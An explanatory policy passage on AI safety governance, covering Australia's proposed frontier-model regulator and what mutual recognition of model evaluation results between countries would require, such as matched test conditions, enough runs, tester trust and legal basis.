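In November 2026, two months after its prime minister confirmed the Medicare breach, Australia set out a plan for a regulator advised by the country's AI institute. The plan separates technical judgement from legal power. The institute's scientists could report that a model is dangerous without deciding whether the danger justifies a ban, and the regulator wouldn't need to build its own laboratory.

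Britain already has part of this structure, since UK AISI contributes to regulatory regimes, but it has no regulator specifically for frontier models. If Australia had such a regulator, its institute could have the attention of an official with legal powers, which the American centre has often lacked.

UK AISI gets models early because companies volunteer them, and companies may be less forthcoming if the scientists who test their models also advise someone who can punish them. Australia could reduce this problem by making access compulsory, but its leverage is limited because it has a small share of developers' customers. Australia will probably have to rely on larger partners' tests for some models, so it would probably benefit from mutual recognition.

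### What mutual recognition would require

Mutual recognition can mean accepting another country's measurements or accepting its decisions. Accepting measurements is much easier, because the countries have to agree on how to test but not on how much risk to tolerate. If a British tester found that a model completed 62% of a set of cyberattacks, Australia could accept that figure and still set its own limit at 50%, while another country set its limit at 70%.

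The two testers have to agree on the method in detail. They must examine the same version of the model, with safeguards either on in both tests or off in both, and give it the same tools and token budget. Otherwise, their results could differ even if neither made a mistake. For example, if a model completed 40% of the tasks with one country's small token budget and 70% with the other's larger one, it would be below a 50% threshold in the first country and above it in the second.

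They also need enough runs. If two equally good testers each gave a model ten attempts at a task it completes half the time, their results would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. With 100 attempts each, a gap of 30 successes would be extremely rare. An agreement that didn't specify the number of runs would lead to many disputes caused only by chance.

Each country then needs a reason to trust the other's testers. Two bodies can build trust by testing the same model separately and comparing results before discussing them. The British and American bodies have published joint assessments, most recently of Kimi K3. These are useful practice, but they reveal less about each tester's reliability than separate tests would. Accreditation by an outside body could also help, as it does for ordinary laboratories.

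In computer security, countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, including the United States, Britain and Australia, already accept certificates that other members issue for products such as firewalls. But they generally do so only for fairly shallow examinations, and they don't have to accept a foreign certificate for the most sensitive government uses. An agreement on AI would probably have similar limits. Countries might accept each other's results on jailbreaks or ordinary cyber tasks, but keep weapons tests for themselves or for allies they already share intelligence with.

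The agreement would also need rules for handling changes after a test. A software certificate can stay useful for years, but a developer may update a frontier model every few weeks or sell the same model with different filters in different countries. The testers would have to say which updates require a new test and tell each other when an incident casts doubt on an old result.

The larger obstacle at present is legal. Recognition saves a developer from a second test only if some law requires that test, and neither the British nor the American government can yet give a frontier model an approval for others to recognise. Europe is the obvious place to start because its law already requires evaluations. The Commission could say which results from UK AISI or CAISI it will accept as evidence from developers, and on what conditions. It could hardly accept results from the NSA's cyber reviews,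 because it isn't allowed to see their benchmark or threshold.
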